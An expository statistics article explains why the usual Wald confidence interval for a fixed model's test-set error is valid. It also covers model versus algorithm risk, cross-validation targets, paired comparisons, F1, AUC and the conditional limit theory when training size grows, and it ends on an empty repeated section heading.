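# Confidence intervals for a trained model's test-set performance when the training data are held fixed

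## What is a confidence interval for a trained model's error meant to cover?

A confidence interval for a trained model's error is a range of values around an error rate measured on a limited number of examples. In machine learning, the usual practice is to train a model on one set of examples and report the proportion it gets wrong on another, the test set. A different test set of the same size would have given a somewhat different proportion, and the interval indicates how large such differences tend to be. If a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 new examples wrong, the measured error is 8%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%.

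The quantity that range should contain is less obvious. "The error" can mean this one model's error on all the examples it might be given, or the average error of the models the training method produces, and the two can differ by more than the width of the interval.

### Data, models and loss

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, describes a company that wants to sell an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company collects many cells and has a human expert classify each one, so every example is a pair $(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the cell's measurements and $Y$ is its correct type. The examples are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution $P$, the population. The company builds its classifier from $n$ of the examples,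 the training set, and holds out $m$ others, the test set, to check it. A learning algorithm turns a training set into a fitted model, a function $\hat f$ that assigns a prediction $\hat f(x)$ to any input $x$.

A loss function $\ell(\hat f(x), y)$ scores each prediction against the correct answer. For classification the common choice is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions it is often the squared error, $(y - \hat f(x))^2$. The measured error is the average loss on the test set:

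$$\hat R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(\hat f(X_i), Y_i).$$

With 0-1 loss, the error is the proportion of mistakes, and accuracy is one minus the error. An interval for the error therefore converts into one for accuracy. For example, an error interval of 6.3% to 9.7% corresponds to an accuracy interval of 90.3% to 93.7%.

### Three targets

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate two quantities that everyday talk about "performance" runs together. The model risk is the expected loss of one fitted model on a new example, with its training data held fixed:

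$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f(X), Y) \mid \text{training data}\big].$$

The average here runs only over the new example $(X, Y)$. For 0-1 loss the model risk is the model's true error rate, the probability that it misclassifies a fresh draw from the population. The algorithm risk averages the model risk over all the training sets of size $n$ that the population could have supplied:

$$R_n(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f_n)\big],$$

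where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm and $\hat f_n$ the model it produces from $n$ random examples. Many algorithms also use random numbers in training, for instance to set the starting weights of a neural network. Luo and Barber treat the random seed as one more input to the algorithm, and the algorithm risk then averages over seeds as well.

Suppose an algorithm produces models with true error rates of 6%, 8% or 10%, each equally often, depending on the training set. Its algorithm risk is 8%. If an analyst's training set produces the 10% model, the model risk is 10%, and a test set of a million examples would give an estimate very close to 10%. A larger test set would not bring the estimate to 8%, because every test example measures the error of the same model.

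The third target arises from cross-validation. Setting aside a test set leaves fewer examples for training, and Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, observe that practitioners rarely want to leave potentially valuable examples out of the final model. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the analyst instead divides all $N$ available examples at random into $k$ equal groups, called folds. For each fold, the analyst fits a model to the other $k-1$ folds and records its loss on every example in the fold left out. Each example then has one held-out loss, which is the loss from a model that did not train on it. The cross-validation estimate is the average of the $N$ held-out losses. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, the analyst fits ten models, each trained on 900 examples and tested on the other 100.

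Every example therefore plays two roles, which O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, make the basis of their analysis: it affects the estimate through its own held-out loss and through the models that it helps to fit. The estimate also no longer concerns a single model. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, aim their intervals at the $k$-fold test error, the average model risk of the $k$ models from one run:

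$$R_{\text{cv}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R\big(\hat f^{(j)}\big),$$

with $\hat f^{(j)}$ the model that the analyst fitted without fold $j$. The cross-validation estimate would arrive at this number if each of the $k$ models could face an unlimited supply of new examples. Like the model risk, it changes when the data change. It also changes when the same data fall into different folds. The literature is split over which target to use: O'Connell and Speiser list work that centres the cross-validation estimate on the algorithm risk beside the work of Bayle and colleagues, and they cite a stability condition, proved in 2025, under which the two targets coincide.

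### Who needs which target

The maker of the blood-cell instrument sells one classifier and wants to advertise its accuracy, so the relevant number is the model risk. Dietterich contrasts this with a company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter. The program learns from the messages that each user flags, so every customer ends up with a different model. The company has to choose a learning algorithm, so the right target is algorithm risk. Algorithm risk also interests a researcher who proposes a new learning method, because the researcher's claim extends to models that other people will train on other data.

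In 1998, Dietterich built this distinction into a taxonomy of nine statistical questions, divided by whether the analyst studies classifiers or algorithms and by how much data there is. For a finished classifier and a sample large enough to set aside a separate test set, he recommends a binomial confidence interval based on the number of mistakes on the test examples. This interval applies however the classifier was made, even if an engineer wrote it after interviewing an expert. For a classifier trained on a small sample with nothing left over for testing, Dietterich sees no direct way to estimate its accuracy. Researchers commonly ask instead how accurate the algorithm's models are when trained on random training sets of about the same size.

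Luo and Barber call the two questions EvaluateModel and EvaluateAlg. They object that papers often draw conclusions about an algorithm, such as that logistic regression does well on some problem, from a test of one fitted model. They consider neither question more important in general, but they prove that EvaluateAlg is much harder to answer without assumptions. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) similarly distinguishes practitioners who deploy a specific model from researchers who compare fitting algorithms.

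An interval for the model risk has to allow for fewer sources of chance than one for the algorithm risk. Dietterich lists four sources: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and mislabelled examples. For the model risk, the training set and random seed are already fixed, so only the test data, including any mislabelled examples, still vary. For the algorithm risk all four sources count, and Dietterich concludes that the analyst has to run the algorithm several times to measure how much its models vary.

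Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who compared 13 interval methods, found it not uncommon for researchers to propose a method without formally specifying what it should cover. Papers also use "generalization error" for both model risk and algorithm risk. Leaving the target unstated can be harmless. An interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and if the risks of the fitted models converge faster than that, the gap between model risk and algorithm risk becomes negligible relative to the width. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues warn that the risks of flexible methods such as random forests usually do not converge that fast when the data have many input variables, and that the gap can then be substantial.

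### What coverage means

Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934 and developed them further in 1937. The idea concerns a procedure and its record over many uses. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity and let $L$ and $U$ be the two ends of the interval, which the analyst computes from the data $D$. The coverage of the procedure is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(L(D) \le \theta \le U(D)\big),$$

the probability that the interval contains $\theta$. In this expression, as Nobel (2025), in *Interval Estimation*, stresses, the data are random and the parameter is fixed. The nominal level, written $1-\alpha$, is the coverage that the designer of the procedure intended, and 95% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.05$. In the strict definition, which Balakrishnan (2019), in *Lecture 25*, gives to statistics students at Carnegie Mellon, the coverage must reach $1-\alpha$ for every distribution that the analyst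 regards as possible. Many procedures in machine learning meet only a weaker standard. Bayle and colleagues call an interval asymptotically exact if its coverage converges to the nominal level as the sample grows, which leaves open how close it comes at any particular sample size.

People very often misread these intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. One study gave 562 Dutch students and researchers a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and six statements about it, all scored as false. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have since criticised the questionnaire's method, though later surveys also found high rates of misinterpretation. One of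 the six statements was that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. The same mistake for the classifier with 80 mistakes would be to say that its true error rate has a 95% probability of lying between 6.3% and 9.7%. The true rate is a single number that is either in that range or outside it. The 95% is how often intervals from the same procedure contain the true rate over many test sets.

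An interval's actual coverage can also differ from its nominal coverage. Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 examples with 1,000 input variables each, fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and computed the usual cross-validation interval at a nominal level of 90%. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the nominal level.

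Neyman's definition of a confidence interval requires a fixed target. The model risk is fixed only while the training data are, and it changes when the training set is redrawn, as does the $k$-fold test error. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues therefore use a broader notion, the coverage interval, whose target may depend on the data. For the model risk, coverage over repeated test sets with one training set held fixed (training-conditional coverage) may differ from coverage over repeated draws of both sets (marginal coverage).

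### The limit theorems behind the intervals

In one textbook case an interval has exactly its nominal coverage. Take $m$ independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and known standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $\bar W$ for their average. Nobel gives the coverage of the interval $\bar W \pm c\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ as $1 - 2\Phi(-c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $c = 1.96$ that is 95%, whatever $\mu$ may be. The quantity $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ is the standard error of the average, the standard deviation that the average would show over repeated samples. (The same name often refers to an estimate of that quantity.)

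Losses are not normal, and a 0-1 loss takes only two values. The central limit theorem closes most of the gap. If $W_1, \dots, W_m$ are independent draws from any one distribution with mean $\mu$ and a finite, non-zero variance $\sigma^2$, then for large $m$ their average has approximately a normal distribution:

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\bar W - \mu)}{\sigma} \xrightarrow{d} N(0,1).$$

The arrow with a $d$ stands for convergence in distribution, meaning that probabilities for the left-hand side approach those for a standard normal variable. For a classifier whose true error rate is 8%, the 0-1 loss has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the standard error on 1,000 test examples is about 0.9 percentage points. In roughly 95% of such test sets, the measured error falls within 1.7 points of 8%. The test losses of one fixed model satisfy the independence condition, but held-out losses from cross-validation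 do not, because the folds share training data, so Bayle and colleagues had to prove a separate central limit theorem for them.

The formula also contains $\sigma$, which nobody knows in practice. An analyst can estimate it from the sample, and the estimate is useful if it is consistent, meaning that it converges in probability to the true value. A sequence $V_m$ converges in probability to a constant $c$ if, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

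$$\mathbb{P}\big(|V_m - c| > \varepsilon\big) \to 0,$$

so that misses larger than the margin become as rare as one likes. Slutsky's theorem, which Balakrishnan (2019), in *Lecture 6*, states alongside the central limit theorem, connects the two kinds of convergence:

$$\text{if } U_m \xrightarrow{d} U \text{ and } V_m \xrightarrow{p} c, \text{ then } U_m + V_m \xrightarrow{d} U + c \text{ and } U_m V_m \xrightarrow{d} cU.$$

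Adding a term that converges to 0 in probability ($c = 0$ in the sum) therefore does not change a normal limit. Neither does multiplying by a factor that converges to 1 in probability. The ratio of the true $\sigma$ to a consistent estimate of it is such a factor, so the analyst can replace $\sigma$ with the estimate in the central limit theorem and keep the same limit.

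## Why does the usual test-set interval work once the training data are fixed?

Once the training data are fixed, the fitted model is a fixed function, and the test set is a random sample for measuring its performance. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call the resulting interval "a trivial application of the central limit theorem", but each step of the argument needs an assumption.

### From test losses to an interval

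Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data together with any random seed used in training, and $L_i = \ell(\hat f(X_i), Y_i)$ for the loss on test example $i$. Assume that the $m$ test examples are independent draws from the population $P$, and that they are independent of $\mathcal{D}$. Given $\mathcal{D}$, every $L_i$ is then the same function applied to a separate independent draw, so the test losses are i.i.d. Their common mean is

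$$\mathbb{E}[L_i \mid \mathcal{D}] = R(\hat f),$$

which is the definition of the model risk. The measured error $\hat R$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model risk.

The rest of the argument does not depend on how the model was trained, as long as the test examples had no influence on the model. The model may be a neural network with far more parameters than training examples, or its makers may have tried hundreds of settings on the training data before choosing one. If it has overfitted, its model risk is high, and the test set gives an unbiased estimate of that high risk.

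Conditioning on the training data is what makes the losses independent. If the training set is random too, two test losses share the same random model, and their covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L_1, L_2) = \operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f)\big).$$

For the algorithm whose models have true error rates of 6%, 8% or 10% equally often, a mistake on one test example makes it a little more likely that the model is the 10% one, and so makes a mistake on the next example more likely. With the training data fixed, the model's true error rate $R(\hat f)$ is a constant, and the covariance between mistakes on different test examples is zero.

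The next step applies the central limit theorem to the losses. It requires their variance, $\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(L_i \mid \mathcal{D})$, to be finite and greater than zero. The 0-1 loss always has a finite variance, and the variance is zero only for a model that is always right or always wrong. Squared error can have an infinite variance if the model occasionally makes enormous errors. When the condition holds,

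$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,\big(\hat R - R(\hat f)\big)}{\sigma} \xrightarrow{d} N(0,1) \quad \text{given } \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $m$ grows while the model stays the same. If the training sample grows too, the limit needs a further condition, because the losses then come from a different model at each sample size.

The sample variance of the test losses serves as the estimate of $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - \hat R)^2 = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i^2 - \hat R^2\right).$$

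The second form shows why this estimate is consistent. The $L_i$ are i.i.d. given $\mathcal{D}$, so by the law of large numbers the average of the $L_i^2$ converges in probability to $\mathbb{E}[L_i^2 \mid \mathcal{D}]$ and $\hat R$ converges in probability to $R(\hat f)$. The bracket therefore converges to $\sigma^2$, and the factor $m/(m-1)$ converges to 1. This step needs only the finite variance that the central limit theorem already required.

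Since $\hat\sigma$ is consistent, Slutsky's theorem allows it to take the place of $\sigma$ in the normal limit. For large $m$ the ratio $\sqrt{m}\,(\hat R - R(\hat f))/\hat\sigma$ then lies between $-z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_{\alpha/2}$ with probability close to $1-\alpha$, where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the normal quantile, 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving the two inequalities for $R(\hat f)$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat R - z_{\alpha/2}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m} \le R(\hat f) \le \hat R + z_{\alpha/2}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m} \;\Big|\; \mathcal{D}\right) \to 1-\alpha.$$

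This is the Wald interval, and by the formula, its training-conditional coverage converges to the nominal level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use the same argument for tests of large language models, combining the central limit theorem, the sample variance and Slutsky's theorem. They doubt that the limit is a good approximation when the test set is small.

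### Right and wrong answers

With 0-1 loss, $L_i^2 = L_i$, so the bracket in the variance formula reduces to $\hat R(1-\hat R)$. Accuracy $\hat p = 1 - \hat R$ has the same variance, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/m}$ if one ignores the factor $m/(m-1)$. A classifier that gets 870 of 1,000 test examples right has

$$\hat p = 0.87, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{1000}} = 0.0106, \qquad 0.87 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0106 = 0.849 \text{ to } 0.891.$$

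The shortcut of using $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ as the variance works only when every score is 0 or 1. If a test gives partial credit, the variance is smaller, and the interval should use the sample variance computed directly from the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 language models used the shortcut for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

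A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of randomness. If the model answers every question once, the derivation still holds, because each loss depends on one test example and fresh random numbers, so the losses remain i.i.d. The sample variance then includes both sources of randomness. Miller separates it into the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others, and the variance between answers to one question. If the probability of a right answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between answers averages 1/6. Averaging two answers per question halves the second part and cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of repeated answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The analyst has to compute the sample variance from the $m$ per-question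 averages, since several answers to one question are not independent draws.

### Two models on one test set

The same argument applies when comparing two models, A and B, on the same $m$ test examples. Their losses on an example are usually correlated, because an example that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The differences $D_i = L_i^A - L_i^B$ are still i.i.d. once both models are fixed, and their mean is $R(\hat f_A) - R(\hat f_B)$. Every step above therefore applies to the $D_i$, and the interval is their average plus or minus $z_{\alpha/2}$ times the standard error computed from the $D_i$. This holds whether or not A and B learned from the same data, and even if B is a modified copy of A.

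The variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_i) = \operatorname{Var}(L_i^A) + \operatorname{Var}(L_i^B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(L_i^A, L_i^B).$$

An analyst who treats the two results as unrelated leaves out the covariance. Take accuracies of 0.85 and 0.83 on 1,000 examples, where only A is right on 60 examples and only B on 40. Both are right on 790 and both are wrong on 110. The difference in correctness is 1 on 60 examples, $-1$ on 40 and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.02 and its variance is $0.1 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. The paired interval is

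$$0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{1000}} = 0.0004 \text{ to } 0.0396.$$

If we ignore the covariance, the variance is $0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.83 \times 0.17 = 0.2686$, and the interval runs from about $-0.012$ to $0.052$. Zero lies well inside this interval, whereas the paired interval just excludes it. Comparing the two models' separate intervals, 0.828 to 0.872 and 0.807 to 0.853, misleads in the same way because they overlap widely.

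Computing the paired interval requires both models' results on each example, not just their accuracies. If the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.83 on 1,000 examples, the number of examples on which exactly one model is right could be anywhere from 20 to 320. The standard error of the difference could therefore be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.018, compared with 0.016 without pairing. Pairing narrows the interval only when the models tend to fail on the same examples.

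Two language models' scores on the same test questions are usually positively correlated. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, that is half the unpaired variance and implies a correlation of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 points in a paired one. If the analyst also averages many answers per problem, the paired comparison can detect gaps of 2 to 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so these results may not hold for other kinds of scores.

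### Precision and F1

Some metrics are not averages over test examples. Precision is the share of true positives among the examples that a classifier labels positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

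The denominators change with the test set, so the central limit theorem does not apply directly. It does apply to the proportions of test examples that fall into each category, and the delta method carries the normal limit over to a smooth function $g$ of them. If $\sqrt m(\hat\theta - \theta)$ converges to $N(0, \Sigma)$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\sqrt m\,\big(g(\hat\theta) - g(\theta)\big) = \nabla g(\theta)^\top \sqrt m\,(\hat\theta - \theta) + \text{a term that vanishes in probability}.$$

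Slutsky's theorem implies that the last term does not affect the limit, which is $N(0, \nabla g^\top \Sigma \nabla g)$. The theorem also justifies replacing $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ in the variance with their estimates.

For precision $\hat q$, the calculation gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/(TP+FP)}$. This is the ordinary formula for a proportion, with the number of examples the model predicts to be positive in place of $m$.

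Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, take a short route to F1. Let $\nu = TP + FP + FN$, the number of examples that are positive, labelled positive, or both. The share of true positives among them, $F^* = TP/\nu$, is again a proportion, with variance $F^*(1-F^*)/\nu$. Since $F_1 = 2F^*/(1+F^*)$, the delta method only has to multiply the standard error of $F^*$ by the slope of this curve, $2/(1+F^*)^2$. Bowyer and colleagues start from all four categories, including true negatives, and obtain

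$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat F_1) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat F_1(1-\hat F_1)(2-\hat F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}.$$

The two formulas are algebraically equal. Suppose the classifier with 870 right answers has 120 true positives, 50 false positives, 80 false negatives and 750 true negatives. Its F1 score is 0.649 with a standard error of 0.029, and the 95% interval runs from 0.592 to 0.705, nearly three times as wide as the interval for accuracy. The formula does not use the 750 true negatives, so adding thousands of negative examples that the classifier gets right would narrow the interval for accuracy but leave the one for F1 unchanged.

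### The area under the ROC curve

Many classifiers give each example a score and call it positive if the score is above a threshold the user chooses. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as that threshold varies. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The natural estimate of the AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the proportion of positive–negative pairs in the test set that the model ranks correctly. With 100 positives and 900 negatives there are 90,000 pairs, but they are far from independent because each positive appears in 900 of them.

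DeLong and colleagues published a solution in 1988. For each positive example $i$, let $V_i$ be the share of negatives that score below it. For each negative example $j$, let $W_j$ be the share of positives that score above it. Ties again count half. The estimated AUC is the average of the $V_i$ and also the average of the $W_j$. With $m_1$ positives and $m_0$ negatives, and with $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ as the sample variances of the two sets of shares, the variance estimate is

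$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat{\text{AUC}}) = \frac{s_V^2}{m_1} + \frac{s_W^2}{m_0}.$$

With three positives scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives scored 0.5 and 0.3, the $V_i$ are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the $W_j$ are 2/3 and 1. Both sets average 0.833. The variance estimate is $0.083/3 + 0.056/2 = 0.056$. Five examples are far too few for a usable interval, but the arithmetic is the same for larger test sets. The 2018 paper *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* builds the Wald interval from this variance.

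 The 2018 paper traces the method to earlier work by Sen, from 1960.

The estimate works because, in a large test set, $V_i$ depends almost entirely on the score of example $i$, and $W_j$ on the score of example $j$. The error of the estimated AUC is then close to the sum of two averages, one over the positives and one over the negatives. The terms in each average are i.i.d. because the model is fixed, so the central limit theorem applies to both, and by Slutsky's theorem the small remainder does not affect the limit. This argument requires that neither class become vanishingly rare as the test set grows. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) reports a proof of consistency under that condition and shows that the estimate can be biased in small samples. The bias shrinks as the product of the two class sizes grows.

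To compare two models on one test set, DeLong's method also estimates the covariance between their AUCs. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated scores for two fixed models with equal AUCs. With 50 examples of each class and two models that ranked at chance and had uncorrelated scores, the method wrongly reported a difference in 5.3% of 20,000 trials, against a nominal 5%. They stress that the method requires nothing of the training procedure except that the training data are independent of the test data. They were replying to researchers who had called the AUC comparison extremely conservative after testing models on the data used to train them. Cross-validation also violates this independence, but it makes the test report too many differences. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine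 learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied DeLong's test to the results of one 10-fold run, and it reported a difference between equally good models 21% of the time.

An analyst can also avoid formulas by using the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement thousands of times and recomputes the metric each time without retraining the model. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, used it to study 19 trained classifiers on each of 12 medical imaging tasks. To narrow the 95% interval to a width of 0.05, a typical model needed about 1,000 test images for balanced accuracy, which averages the recall of each class, and more than 1,000 for the AUC.

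## Does the argument still hold when the training sample grows too?

People who gather more data usually train on part of it, so a larger test set comes with a new model, and the limit for a fixed model no longer applies directly. For example, an analyst who always holds out a fifth of the data has $m = n/4$, so both numbers grow together. The usual interval still works if the test set grows fast enough to offset any increase in the skewness or tail heaviness of the losses.

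### A new model at every sample size

Let $\mathcal{D}_n$ be the training data at size $n$, together with any random seed, and let $\hat f_n$ be the resulting model. The number of test examples $m$ now depends on $n$. Given $\mathcal{D}_n$, the test losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$ are i.i.d. with mean $R(\hat f_n)$ and variance $\sigma_n^2 = \operatorname{Var}(L_i \mid \mathcal{D}_n)$. The losses form a triangular array with one row for each $n$. The rows get longer as $n$ grows, and the distribution of the losses changes from row to row. The mean and variance of each row are also random, because they depend on $\mathcal{D}_n$.

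The ordinary central limit theorem concerns draws from one distribution. For any single model, it guarantees that the normal approximation becomes accurate once the test size $m$ is large enough, but how large depends on the model. If the model changes with the training size $n$, the required test size may grow as fast as $m$ itself, so the approximation may never become accurate.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct label is 1 exactly when the input is at least 1/2. The algorithm places its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1. The model errs only on inputs between 1/2 and that threshold, an interval whose average length is about $1/n$. With $m = n$ test examples, the model makes about one mistake on average at every sample size, and it makes none in about half of all repetitions. The distribution of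 the number of mistakes never comes close to normal, although the central limit theorem holds for every model the algorithm can produce.

The proof therefore needs a notion of convergence that allows for a new training set at each $n$. Define the standardised error of the estimate as

$$T_n = \frac{\sqrt m\,\big(\hat R - R(\hat f_n)\big)}{\sigma_n}.$$

The aim is to show that, for every $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(T_n \le t \mid \mathcal{D}_n) \xrightarrow{p} \Phi(t).$$

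The left-hand side is random because each training set has its own conditional probability. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) uses this definition and contrasts it with older ones, which condition on the same information at every sample size.

### The normal limit given the training data

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation at each sample size. If $m$ independent draws come from a distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and finite third absolute moment $\beta$, the distribution function of their sum divided by $\sqrt m$ differs from $\Phi$ by at most $C\beta/\sqrt m$ at every point, where $C$ is a universal constant. Shevtsova (2011) showed in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* that $C$ can be 0.4748, and later lowered this to 0.469. $C$ cannot be smaller than about 0.4097.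 He and Cheng (2026) proved in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* that this lower limit is valid for all sufficiently large samples, although the threshold they give is extremely large.

The theorem applies separately to each row of the array. Given $\mathcal{D}_n$, the standardised losses $Z_i = (L_i - R(\hat f_n))/\sigma_n$ are i.i.d. with mean 0 and variance 1, and $T_n$ is their sum divided by $\sqrt m$. Hence

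$$\sup_x \big|\mathbb{P}(T_n \le x \mid \mathcal{D}_n) - \Phi(x)\big| \le \frac{0.469\,\beta_n}{\sqrt m}, \qquad \beta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[|Z_i|^3 \mid \mathcal{D}_n\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|L_i - R(\hat f_n)|^3 \mid \mathcal{D}_n\big]}{\sigma_n^3}.$$

The symbol $\sup_x$ stands for the largest gap over all $x$. The right-hand side is random, but only through $\beta_n$. Assume that

$$\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt m} \xrightarrow{p} 0,$$

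with $\sigma_n > 0$ with probability tending to one. The conditional distribution of $T_n$ then tends to the normal in probability. The assumption forces $m$ to grow without limit, since $\beta_n$ is never below 1. It places no restriction on how $m$ compares with $n$.

### The estimated variance

The interval uses $\hat\sigma$ in place of $\sigma_n$, so the ratio of the two has to converge to 1. For a fixed model the law of large numbers settles this, but in an array the law needs a moment condition of its own. In terms of the standardised losses,

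$$\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2} = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i^2 - \bar Z^2\right).$$

Given the training data, $\bar Z^2$ has mean $1/m$, so it converges to 0 in probability. The remaining step is to show that the average of the $Z_i^2$ tends to 1.

An inequality published by von Bahr and Esseen in 1965 does this without requiring a fourth moment. *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018) uses it for a law of large numbers of the same kind. For independent variables with mean 0, the expected 3/2 power of the absolute value of their sum is at most twice the sum of their expected absolute 3/2 powers. We apply it to the variables $Z_i^2 - 1$. Since $|Z_i^2 - 1|^{3/2} \le |Z_i|^3 + 1$ and $\beta_n \ge 1$, we get

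$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i^2 - 1\right|^{3/2} \Big|\; \mathcal{D}_n\right] \le \frac{2m(\beta_n+1)}{m^{3/2}} \le \frac{4\beta_n}{\sqrt m}.$$

Given the training data, the probability that the average differs from 1 by more than $\eta$ is at most $4\beta_n/(\eta^{3/2}\sqrt m)$, by Markov's inequality. This bound tends to zero under the assumption already made for the normal limit, so estimating the variance requires no further assumption.

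### Slutsky's theorem given the training data

The conditional form of Slutsky's theorem says that if $T_n$ converges to a normal distribution given $\mathcal{D}_n$, and if $a_n \to 1$ and $b_n \to 0$ in probability, then $a_nT_n + b_n$ has the same conditional limit. The 2022 paper on conditional independence testing proves this. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026) assumes instead that the small term vanishes given the conditioning variable, meaning that $\mathbb{P}(|b_n| > \delta \mid \mathcal{D}_n) \to 0$ in probability for every $\delta > 0$. The two assumptions are equivalent because $\mathbb{P}(|b_n| > \delta)$ is the average of these conditional probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so it tends to zero exactly when they tend to zero in probability.

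For the interval, we can check the step directly. Write $z$ for $z_{\alpha/2}$ and let

$$C_n = \mathbb{P}\big(|T_n| \le z\,\hat\sigma/\sigma_n \mid \mathcal{D}_n\big),$$

which is the training-conditional coverage. Choose a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Whenever $\hat\sigma/\sigma_n$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, the interval contains the model risk if $|T_n| \le z(1-\varepsilon)$ and misses it if $|T_n| > z(1+\varepsilon)$. The Berry–Esseen bound applies at both ends of each range, and the normal density never exceeds 0.4, so

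$$|C_n - (1-\alpha)| \le \frac{0.938\,\beta_n}{\sqrt m} + 0.8\,\varepsilon z + \mathbb{P}\left(\left|\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_n} - 1\right| > \varepsilon \;\Big|\; \mathcal{D}_n\right).$$

As $n$ grows, the first and last terms tend to zero in probability. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $C_n \to 1-\alpha$ in probability.

### From conditional to marginal coverage

Marginal coverage is the average of the conditional coverage over training sets, $\mathbb{E}[C_n]$. Convergence in probability does not usually carry over to averages, because a rare but enormous value can dominate an average. Coverage cannot do this because it always lies between 0 and 1. For any margin $\eta > 0$,

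$$\big|\mathbb{E}[C_n] - (1-\alpha)\big| \le \eta + \mathbb{P}\big(|C_n - (1-\alpha)| > \eta\big).$$

The last term tends to zero, and $\eta$ is arbitrary, so marginal coverage also tends to the nominal level. This is the bounded convergence theorem, which *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) also uses to pass from a conditional limit to an unconditional one.

The argument is also common outside error estimation. For example, *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) fits a model on one part of the data to tell two samples apart. Its proof applies the Berry–Esseen bound conditional on that part, then extends the normal limit to the unconditional distribution.

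### Right and wrong answers

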